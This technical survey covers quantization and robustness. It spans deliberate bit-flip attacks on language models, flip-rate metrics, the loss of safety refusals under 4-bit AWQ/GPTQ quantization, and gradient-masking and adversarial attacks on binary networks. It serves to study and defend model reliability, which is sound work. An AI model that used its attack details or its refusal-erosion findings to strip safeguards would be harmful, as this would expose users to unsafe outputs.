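It takes far fewer bit flips to damage a model when they are chosen deliberately than when they occur at random. Across eight unprotected models, between 2 and 18 chosen flips pushed perplexity above 100. Sometimes one badly placed flip is enough to damage a model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that vulnerability differs greatly between models, with Gemma-2-2B less vulnerable overall than Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They suggest that activation outliers partly explain the differences but did not test this. Flips that harmed a language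 model usually also harmed image-and-text models built from it.

The newer rotation method and an older one designed only to improve rounding both prevented every failure in Liu and Chen's random trials. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The newer method slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and text generation by up to 10%. It also raised the number of deliberate bit flips needed to attack OPT-125M to 79, which makes such an attack harder but not impossible.

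Training can also help against bit errors chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues let an attacker flip up to 320 bits in a CIFAR-10 network. Test error rose above 90% without protection and to 26.22% with their best combination of methods. That is still several times the error of an undamaged network, and the network tested is much smaller than a language model.

### Persistent noise in analog chips

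Analog chips usually make small errors in every weight instead of large errors in a few. Feng and colleagues estimated from the tests with fixed weight errors described earlier that LLaDA could tolerate 9% noise before losing 2% of its performance, three times as much noise as Llama-3. In pairs of smaller models matched in size and training, the model that fills in masked text tolerated 1.4 times as much noise as the left-to-right model at 45 million weights and twice as much at 125 million.

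Fixed errors cannot average out over the many rounds that LLaDA, a diffusion language model, needs for an answer. Feng and colleagues also drew new errors for every round, but this gave no consistent advantage. Delaying the choice of a token did help. When they forced the 45-million-weight model to commit to a token in the first round, 83.5% of what followed differed from the undisturbed text. Waiting for eight rounds reduced this to 26.5%. By then the model had filled in more of the surrounding text, which increased the correct token's lead and made it harder for noise to overturn.

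More rounds therefore make the model more tolerant, but they take more time and energy. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems at 15% noise.

| Rounds | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Seconds per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 | 0.41 J |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.42 | 0.80 J |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 | 1.59 J |
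| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 | 3.15 J |

With 512 rounds, LLaDA's accuracy with noise came close to the 74.8% that Llama-3 reached without it.

LLaDA tolerates small errors throughout its weights but fails when it loses a single channel. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. Rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%. They then removed the most active channel from each model and tested both on a small subset of GSM8K. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 83% to zero, with the model writing the same word over and over, while Llama's fell from 83% to 79%.

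Conzelmann and colleagues found that one channel in LLaDA stays extremely active for every token through the first half of the layers, while much of the remaining information is redundant. This redundancy would explain why rounding does so little harm, and the channel's dominance would explain why removing it does so much. Noise tests do not reveal dependence on a single channel, because they disturb the channel without removing it. Feng and colleagues moved weights away from defective memory columns before measuring the chip, so their noise limits apply to imprecise weights, not missing ones.

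## Checking whether a quantized model still behaves the same

Engineers usually approve a quantized model if its accuracy on standard tests is close to the original's. But accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two models with the same score can disagree on many questions. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after quantization:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
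|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The original and quantized models both answer 75% of the 1,000 questions correctly, but 120 answers (12%) flip between right and wrong. With the same accuracy, as many as 500 answers could flip if the models each made 250 mistakes and had none in common.

### Counting flips

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the flip rate as a measure for compressed language models. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the 16-bit models, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused negligible flips.

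Their definition leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these on multiple-choice tests raised the flip rates by another 20% to 40%. Such changes matter when software acts on every answer, for example by sending a customer's message to one of several departments.

Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil, even though a question with four options has three wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 on MMLU when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to overturn, and one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of them and 5.0% of the right ones.

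Suppose that model had answered 650 of 1,000 questions correctly before quantization. It would now get 33 of those wrong and change its answer on 46 of the 350 it had missed. If a third of those 46 answers changed to the correct option, it would gain about 15 correct answers, for a net loss of 1.8 percentage points. The share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the net loss is usually smaller.

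Quantization can change about half of the tokens a model chooses in a near tie. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) recorded which tokens changed when two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, ran with 4-bit weights and activations. Among tokens with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed in LLaDA and 51% in Dream.

The flip rate therefore depends on how many test questions are close calls. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that chooses between given options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kinds of questions it was trained on and 21.4% on questions from public tests. Close calls made up 4% of the familiar questions and 59% of the public ones. An engineer should count flips on questions that resemble the intended use, including the difficult ones.

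### From divergence to flips

Reports on quantized models often give a divergence between the output probabilities instead of a flip rate. One such measure is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

TV = ½ Σ|p − q|

If the probabilities of three tokens change from (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.42, 0.48, 0.10), the total variation is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08, and the model's top choice changes from the first token to the second. If the first two probabilities had originally been 0.80 and 0.10, the same shift of 0.08 would not have changed the top choice.

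In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared the flip rate with the average total variation in 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. A flip here means any change in the most likely next token, whether or not either token is correct. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means the most likely next token changes roughly 4% of the time.

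The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is harder to interpret. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the margins in proportion to ε, but KL grows in proportion to ε². Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL:

flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

Reducing KL to a quarter of its value only halves the number of flips. The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could correspond to between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens changing.

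Most of this variation arises because KL is an average over tokens. If each token in a 100-token text has a KL of 0.01, the average KL is 0.01 and the average square root of KL is 0.1. If one token in a second 100-token text has a KL of 1 and the rest have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.01. The second text would have far fewer flips for the same reported KL. Mathematics problems are closer to this second case, because the model is nearly certain of most of their tokens.

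KL is still safe for comparing versions of one model on one text. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, Felicio found that KL ranked only 0.2% in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

Total variation is also an imperfect guide to the number of flips. In Khan and Tiwari's model, the ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 for rounded weights on familiar questions but 1.83 on public tests. When they deleted whole layers, the ratio fell to 0.07, because the probabilities became much flatter while the top choice usually stayed the same. An engineer who can run both models is better off counting the flips directly, which takes no more computation than measuring a divergence.

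### Why divergence does not measure quality

A flip can make an answer better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips V from the share f that are improvements. For N questions,

new score = old score + V × (2f − 1)/N

If 120 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half of the flips are improvements. If only 40% are, 48 answers improve and 72 get worse, so the score falls by 24/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points.

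Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model. Across all versions, a higher KL went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. KL still correlated with the number of flips in this group, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral.

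The researchers chose this group's cutoff so that the correlation with quality was insignificant, which makes the result partly circular. Versions that kept at least 99% of the original score showed similar correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but restricting the range of scores also weakens any correlation. With 16 to 22 versions per group, a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

Chance may explain much of the pattern. If 120 answers flip between right and wrong at random, gains and losses typically differ by about √120, or 11 questions. That is 1.1 points on a test of 1,000 questions, which may exceed the real differences between good versions. So although a high KL is a useful warning of damage, the version with the lowest KL among several good ones is not necessarily the best.

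### Agreement from 8 bits down to 2

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, quantized four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to between 8 and 2 bits. They measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. The flip rate follows from it:

flip rate = old accuracy + new accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

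In the example with 1,000 questions, this gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.69 = 0.12. The table applies the formula to the published results on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: flips | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | | 80.8% | |
| 8 bits | 62.8% | 22.3% | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| 6 bits | 62.1% | 22.4% | 71.0% | 15.4% |
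| 5 bits | 61.9% | 21.8% | 71.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 bits | 62.0% | 21.5% | 71.2% | 16.0% |
| 3 bits | 60.4% | 24.1% | 69.4% | 16.8% |
| 2 bits | 54.2% | 27.9% | 68.2% | 18.4% |

Rababah and colleagues give a flip rate of 31.8% for the 6-bit Mistral model, but that figure includes the questions both versions got wrong. The correct flip rate is 15.4%.

Most of the disagreement already appears at 8 bits, where accuracy also falls by about 10 points. A difference in how the software scored the original and quantized models is a more likely cause than rounding, because rounding to 8 bits rarely does so much harm and the accuracy of another model, Vicuna-7B, rose from 59.4% to 69.9%. The comparison is more informative below 8 bits, where agreement with the original hardly changes down to 4 bits and is clearly worse at 2.

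A high flip rate can also mean that a model is guessing. Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit version both scored 52% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, but 45% of the answers flipped. If the two models had guessed independently, 50% would have flipped.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. In the example with 1,000 questions, the two models are both right or both wrong on 88%. Chance alone would give 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so kappa is (88 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5) = 0.68. Vicuna's kappa on Winogrande was only 0.11, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of quantization from that test.

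Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, avoided the scoring problem by running every version of Qwen3-0.6B through the same program. The 8-bit version's answers differed from the original's on 5.0% of the questions, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit version scored 49.8%, but its answers differed from the 8-bit version's on 15.8% of the questions. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8% and half of the answers changed. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another.

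### Subtracting the flips that quantization did not cause

A model's answers can change even if its weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A server may add numbers in a different order after a restart or when it processes more requests in one batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the model's answer when two possible answers have nearly equal scores.

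*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured these effects in two models that choose between fixed options, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion). The tests used the same 2,400 questions throughout and three programs for running models: the Transformers library, vLLM and llama.cpp. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Comparison | Clef-flash | Clef |
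|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4 bits | 20 | 22 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1, Transformers, 16 bits | 8 | 15 |
| From Transformers to vLLM or llama.cpp, 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| From 16 to 8 bits, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| From 16 to 8 bits, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| From 16 to 4 bits, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
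| From 16 to 4 bits, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

To isolate the effect of quantization, an engineer runs the original and the quantized model in the same program, measures the share of answers that differ (the flip rate), and subtracts the flip rate between two runs that should be identical. In vLLM, 4-bit quantization changed 5.79% of Clef-flash's answers. Restarting the 4-bit server changed 0.83%, the largest effect without a change of precision, leaving an excess of 4.96 percentage points. Blagojevich and Sunderland resampled the questions 2,000 times and recalculated both rates each time, giving a 95% interval of 4.00 to 5.96 points for the excess. The subtraction estimates how many additional answers changed but cannot identify which ones.

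The quantized model needs a second run as well as the original. Restarting the 16-bit vLLM server changed at most 4 answers, so rerunning only the original model would have missed most of this noise.

Some set-ups have no such noise. llama.cpp, handling one request at a time, reproduced every result exactly after a restart. Khan and Tiwari also found that varying the batch size and question order at 32-bit precision changed none of 2,294 decisions. In these cases, quantization causes every flip between the original and the quantized model.

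Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran the models on a larger set of 31,275 questions. Clef's 4-bit version for llama.cpp got only six fewer right than the original, because 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

### Changes in reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and quantization might change that reasoning without changing accuracy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) tested this in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 questions from four tests at each of 32, 16 and 4 bits. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points.

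The researchers sorted the answers into six categories:

| Final answer | Category | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No failure | All the steps are present and sound |
| Right | Hollow convergence | Steps are missing or impossible to verify |
| Wrong | Premise hijacking | The model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it |
| Wrong | Shortcut collapse | The model skips necessary steps or makes an unjustified leap |
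| Wrong | Overcounting | The model finds the correct result, then continues unnecessarily |
| Wrong | Confidence snowballing | One early mistake spreads through otherwise correct steps |

A reply that gives 36 as 15% of 240 without showing a calculation is an example of hollow convergence.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned the labels based on the question, the correct answer, the tested model's answer and the reasoning. It sorted the right answers into the first two categories in one pass and the wrong answers into the remaining four in another.

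Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4-bit weights raised the share of wrong answers labelled as shortcut collapse from 44% to 78%, while confidence snowballing fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the quantized model was less able to sustain a long chain of steps and skipped some instead.

The same model's right answers point the other way, because hollow convergence became less common:

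| Model | 32 bits | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Ministral-14B | 30.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

Oladri and colleagues attribute the large shifts to model size, but the two 7-billion-weight models are smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and shifted much less. Llama-3.1-8B's entire shift was also already present at 16 bits, so 4-bit rounding did not cause it. So Llama-3.2-3B is the only model with a large change specific to 4 bits.

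The labels are also uncertain. Two people labelled 300 answers and agreed on 93%, which suggests that people can apply the categories consistently. But a second language model that labelled 600 answers agreed with the first on only 71.3%. Agreement was 80.6% for shortcut collapse and zero for confidence snowballing. Two of the paper's examples of wrong answers are actually correct, including 150 miles for a car that travels for 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour. The rise in skipped steps is plausible for one small model, but the study is too weak to show that quantization generally changes how models reason.

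### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Ordinary accuracy tests contain no such requests, so they cannot show whether a quantized model still refuses them.

A model's choice to refuse a request also has a margin, and rounding errors can overturn that choice. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes this for the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that a model reuses as it writes. If the errors have a standard deviation σ, a refusal has less than a 5% chance of flipping when its margin is above 1.65σ and more than a 25% chance when it is below 0.67σ. If many harmful requests have similar margins, a small increase in error can overturn many refusals at once. Errors can also turn harmful answers into refusals, but a model that refuses almost everything harmful gives too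 few harmful answers for this to offset the losses.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Six of the combinations served as references for the other 45. Most combinations used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, at up to seven levels of precision. The rest used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample texts to choose the rounded weights.

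Three automatic scores measured text quality. One of them, BERTScore, compares a text with a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusals, truthfulness, social bias and prompts meant to bypass the model's safety training. One language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, judged the answers, and another, Claude Sonnet 4, judged 11,470 of them again.

Kadadekar looked for hidden failures, in which refusals fell by at least 10 points while text quality fell by no more than 2. There were nine:

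| Format | Versions tested | Hidden failures | Fall in refusals in those cases, in points | Largest change in refusals according to the judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 0 | | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 0 | | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 0 | | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 14 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 12 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 16, 23 and 62 | 56.8 |
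| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 12, 21, 55 and 68 | 51.4 |

The number of bits alone does not explain the hidden failures. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions had one, but none of the six 4-bit GGUF versions did. None of the sixteen versions at 5, 6 and 8 bits had one either, which is encouraging, but that is a small sample and the models were all small.

The results depend heavily on how refusals are measured. The fall of 68 points comes from the study's direct measure of refusals, while the largest change according to the judge was 57 points. For one 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B, an automatic search for typical refusal phrases differed from the judge by 65 points. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of the answers they both labelled, and all nine hidden failures remained when one judge was replaced with the other. Both judges could still make the same mistakes, and no person checked their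 labels.

The finding that quality held up also depends on rather weak measures. The BERTScore of the smallest Llama model rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, although rounding is unlikely to make a model write better. BERTScore measures similarity to a reference text, which may not reveal a loss of knowledge or reasoning ability. The tests also used only single requests in English.

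Measurements inside the models did not identify the dangerous versions. The activation direction that Kadadekar associated with refusal barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ version, including those that lost most of their refusals. Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning sign, since the dangerous versions tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on these changes flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. But Kadadekar had tuned the score on those versions, so it might miss failures in other models.

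### Preserving safety during quantization

Better quantization methods can reduce the loss. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. They measured safety with SafetyBench, whose multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises safe and unsafe behaviour.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
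|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| Plain rounding | 37.5% | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| Wee and colleagues' method | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

OSTQuant rescales and rotates the weights and activations before rounding. It was not designed specifically for safety, but models quantized with it lost only 1.1 to 5.1 points. Plain rounding did far worse, but it also ruined the models' general abilities, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

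The method of Wee and colleagues starts from OSTQuant and changes the goal that guides the rescaling and rotation. It compares the quantized model with two references, the finished chat model and the same model before its chat and safety training. The quantity to minimise is

KL(chat model, quantized model) − 0.75 × KL(earlier model, quantized model)

The first term keeps the quantized model close to the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the earlier model on the 500 tokens where the earlier model and the chat model differ most, which is where safety training should have had the greatest effect. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B instead of 22.

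The method's advantage over OSTQuant was 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but less than 1 point for the other two models. SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusals directly. A model can select the safe option in a multiple-choice question and still comply with a harmful request, so a developer who uses this method has to test refusals separately.

### A checking procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest, so that a badly damaged version fails early.

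1. **Compare accuracy.** Run the original and the quantized model in the same program, with the same prompts and scoring, on questions that resemble the intended use. Reject the quantized model if the loss is clearly too large. With 120 flips in 1,000 questions, a net loss of up to about 2 points could be due to chance.
2. **Count flips against an unquantized rerun.** Run the original again after a restart and with the batch sizes expected in use, then do the same with the quantized model. Count the answers that became worse, those that became better and those that changed from one wrong answer to another. Subtract the flip rate between repeated runs, and read some of the lost answers to see whether they have a topic or task in common.
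3. **Test each important behaviour directly.** For a public chatbot, this includes refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Other uses may require tests of written reasoning, long texts, program code, calibration or prompts with typing errors. Give both models the same prompts, and have people check a sample of any automatic labels, especially where two judges disagree. If the original refuses 300 harmful requests and the quantized model refuses them all too, the true share of lost refusals on similar requests could still be as high as 1%.

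## Whether the tolerance extends to distorted inputs and to calibration

In their 2016 study, Merolla and colleagues distorted only the weights and tested on ordinary photographs, so their results are not evidence that a network that tolerates distorted weights also copes with distorted inputs or gives trustworthy estimates of its own confidence. They ended with a related speculation, that the brain has a built-in robustness to noise in its synapses and neurons.

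### Average errors and worst cases

Tests of weight tolerance measure an average over random errors. An adversarial input comes from a search for the worst case, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the network makes a mistake. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible:

max L(w, x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here w contains the weights, x is the original image and ε is the attacker's budget. A common budget is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

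Random errors mostly cancel, but an attacker picks errors that add up, so a small average error does not rule out a large worst-case error. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) noted in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that neural networks withstand large amounts of random input noise but still fail on adversarial inputs.

Binarizing a single unit's weights does not protect it against the worst-case change to its inputs. The unit's sum changes most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the sum by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. Binarization with the best scale replaces each |wᵢ| with the average of all of them, so the total Σ|wᵢ| stays the same. For the six-weight unit from the beginning of the report, this total is 2.20 before and after binarization, so moving every input by 0.1 can shift the sum by up to 0.22 in both cases.

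Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, describe earlier experiments in which rounding the activations sometimes removed an adversarial change and sometimes enlarged it. For example, when activations are rounded to whole numbers, a move from 0.30 to 0.40 disappears because both values round to 0, but a move from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes a jump from 0 to 1, ten times the original change. A change of 0.1 pushes a random activation across a rounding border only about one time in ten, but an attacker can target activations that are close to a border.

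### Binary networks under attack

Galloway and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They compared full-precision networks with two kinds of network whose hidden layers had binary weights and activations. One of these kinds also had a small learned scale in those layers.

The simplest attack in the study, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It is a white-box attack because it requires the network's weights. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the network's answers, trains a substitute network to imitate them, and attacks the substitute. The table shows accuracy for the largest networks, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

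| Network | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.1 | White-box, ε = 0.3 | Black-box, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 97.7% | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned scale | 98.8% | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network did best against white-box attacks and worst against black-box ones. This is suspicious, because an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one without them. The learned scale also removed all of the binary network's advantage against white-box attacks, even though it improved ordinary accuracy.

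Galloway and colleagues recognised the problem as gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradient gives it no useful direction. Adversarial images still exist near the original, and an attacker can find them with another method.

They also tried a stronger attack that refines the adversarial image over many steps. After 100 steps, the best full-precision network was 1.8% accurate. A binary network that drew one layer's weights at random for each use was still 71% accurate, but this fell to 38% after 1,000 steps. Bernhard and colleagues objected that random gradients can make a defence look better than it is. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws to recover a useful direction.

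### How the gradient disappears

Sign functions have a slope of zero, so the true gradient of a network with binary activations gives an attacker no information. Attackers therefore use the straight-through estimator to substitute nonzero slopes, as in training, but the resulting gradient may point in the wrong direction.

Networks with binary weights and ordinary activations can hide their gradients too, because their output scores are often very large. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

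∂L/∂x = (p − y) J

where p contains the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J contains the slopes of the scores with respect to the pixels. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p is nearly equal to y and the gradient nearly vanishes.

Galloway and colleagues found that a plain binary network's scores were about four times as large as those of the other two kinds. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 30. The probability of the other class is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The gradient is tiny, but FGSM uses only its sign, so the attack still works. If all the scores are four times as large, the lead is 120 and the probability is about 10⁻⁵². This is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient is then also zero, and the attack fails. The network is no more robust, since multiplying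 all the scores by four does not change which images it gets wrong.

### Attacks with a restored gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, solved this problem by multiplying the scores by a number β before calculating the loss. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the attack still targets the network's real decisions. The gradient becomes

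β (p(β) − y) J

A small β makes the probabilities less extreme, which enlarges p − y, but it also shrinks the gradient directly, so the best value is a compromise. One of the two rules for choosing β starts with a value that makes the average stretching effect of J equal 1, then caps it to keep the correct class's probability below 99%. With ten classes and a gap of γ between the highest and lowest scores, any β below 6.79/γ guarantees this. For a gap of 120, that limit is 0.057.

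They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and keeps the total change within the budget, here 8/255. The table shows the networks' accuracy under this attack.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Ordinary PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
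| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Almost all of the apparent 78% robustness of VGG-16 with binary weights and activations was false. Trying 20 random starts revealed only part of this.

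Gupta and Ajanthan had also checked a binary ResNet-18 for signs of gradient masking and found two. PGD did not succeed more often when given more steps, and adversarial images made for a full-precision network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did. Raising the perturbation budget lowered accuracy in the normal way, so that check alone would not have revealed the masking.

An attack that doesn't use gradients is a useful further check, but it can also be too weak. The Square attack, which tries random changes to square patches, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.41%. When the activations were also binary, accuracy under the attack was still 21.45%, although the rescaled attack had shown that the network's true robustness was close to zero.

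Binary networks can gain real resistance to attacks through adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set. Under the strongest attack on each network, a full-precision ResNet-18 trained this way had 47% accuracy, and three versions with binary weights had between 39% and 42%, a drop of 5 to 8 percentage points.

### The 2023 benchmark

In *ARBiBench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested seven binarization methods on ResNet-18 with ten attacks. They divided accuracy under attack by accuracy without it, so that less accurate networks would not be at a disadvantage. The table averages these scores over several attacks of each type.

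| Dataset | What the attacker sees | Full precision | Seven binary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weights | 32.2% | 6.1% to 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output probabilities | 27.9% | 24.1% to 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Final answer | 50.7% | 73.3% to 78.1% |
| ImageNet | Weights | 14.2% | 27.1% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Output probabilities | 10.9% | 19.5% to 21.7% |
| ImageNet | Final answer | 64.4% | 73.1% to 77.6% |

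On CIFAR-10, every binary network was less robust than the full-precision one when the attacker had the weights. On ImageNet, the binary networks were more robust, but the main perturbation budget there was 0.003, a tenth of the usual one and less than a single brightness step in an ordinary image file. At the usual budget, white-box attacks reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero, so their advantage on ImageNet is of little use for security.

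Gradient masking probably does not explain all of that advantage. Gupta and Ajanthan found no sign of it in binary ImageNet networks, which usually keep their first and last layers at full precision. Zhao and colleagues investigated the reversal using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The full-precision network was more robust with 6,000 images per class, but the binary network was more robust with fewer images. The binary network was also more robust when both networks were much narrower, while image resolution did not affect which network was more robust. Binary weights may act as a regularizer that helps most when data or capacity is scarce.

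Binary networks resist some black-box attacks better than full-precision networks, but the advantage is less consistent than Zhao and colleagues conclude. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven binary networks did slightly worse than full precision when the attacker could see the probabilities. The clear gains come mostly from one attack, an evolutionary search that uses only the final answer. On ImageNet, another attack of that kind did more damage to the binary networks than to the full-precision one. These tests also limited the attacker to between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, so a high score may only mean that adversarial images are harder to find.

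### Random noise in the input

Noise from a sensor or a patient's movement is not designed to cause errors, so it resembles weight noise more closely than an attack does. Unlike weight noise, it enters at the input, so it passes through every layer, and binary activations can amplify it along the way.

A theorem in *Binary Ensemble Neural Network* (2018) states that, for a single layer with Gaussian input noise, binary weights make the output more sensitive to noise if the original weights have a standard deviation below 1, which is almost always true. This result depends on how the weights are scaled, because the theorem's binary weights have size 1 and no shared scaling factor. If the original weights are typically 0.05, the binary ones make the noise about 20 times as large, but they also enlarge the useful signal.

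A fairer comparison gives both weight vectors the same length. Independent input noise then affects both sums equally, but the sign vector's sum responds only 0.8 times as strongly to input along the original weight vector. By this measure, binarizing normally distributed weights lowers a unit's signal-to-noise ratio by about 20%.

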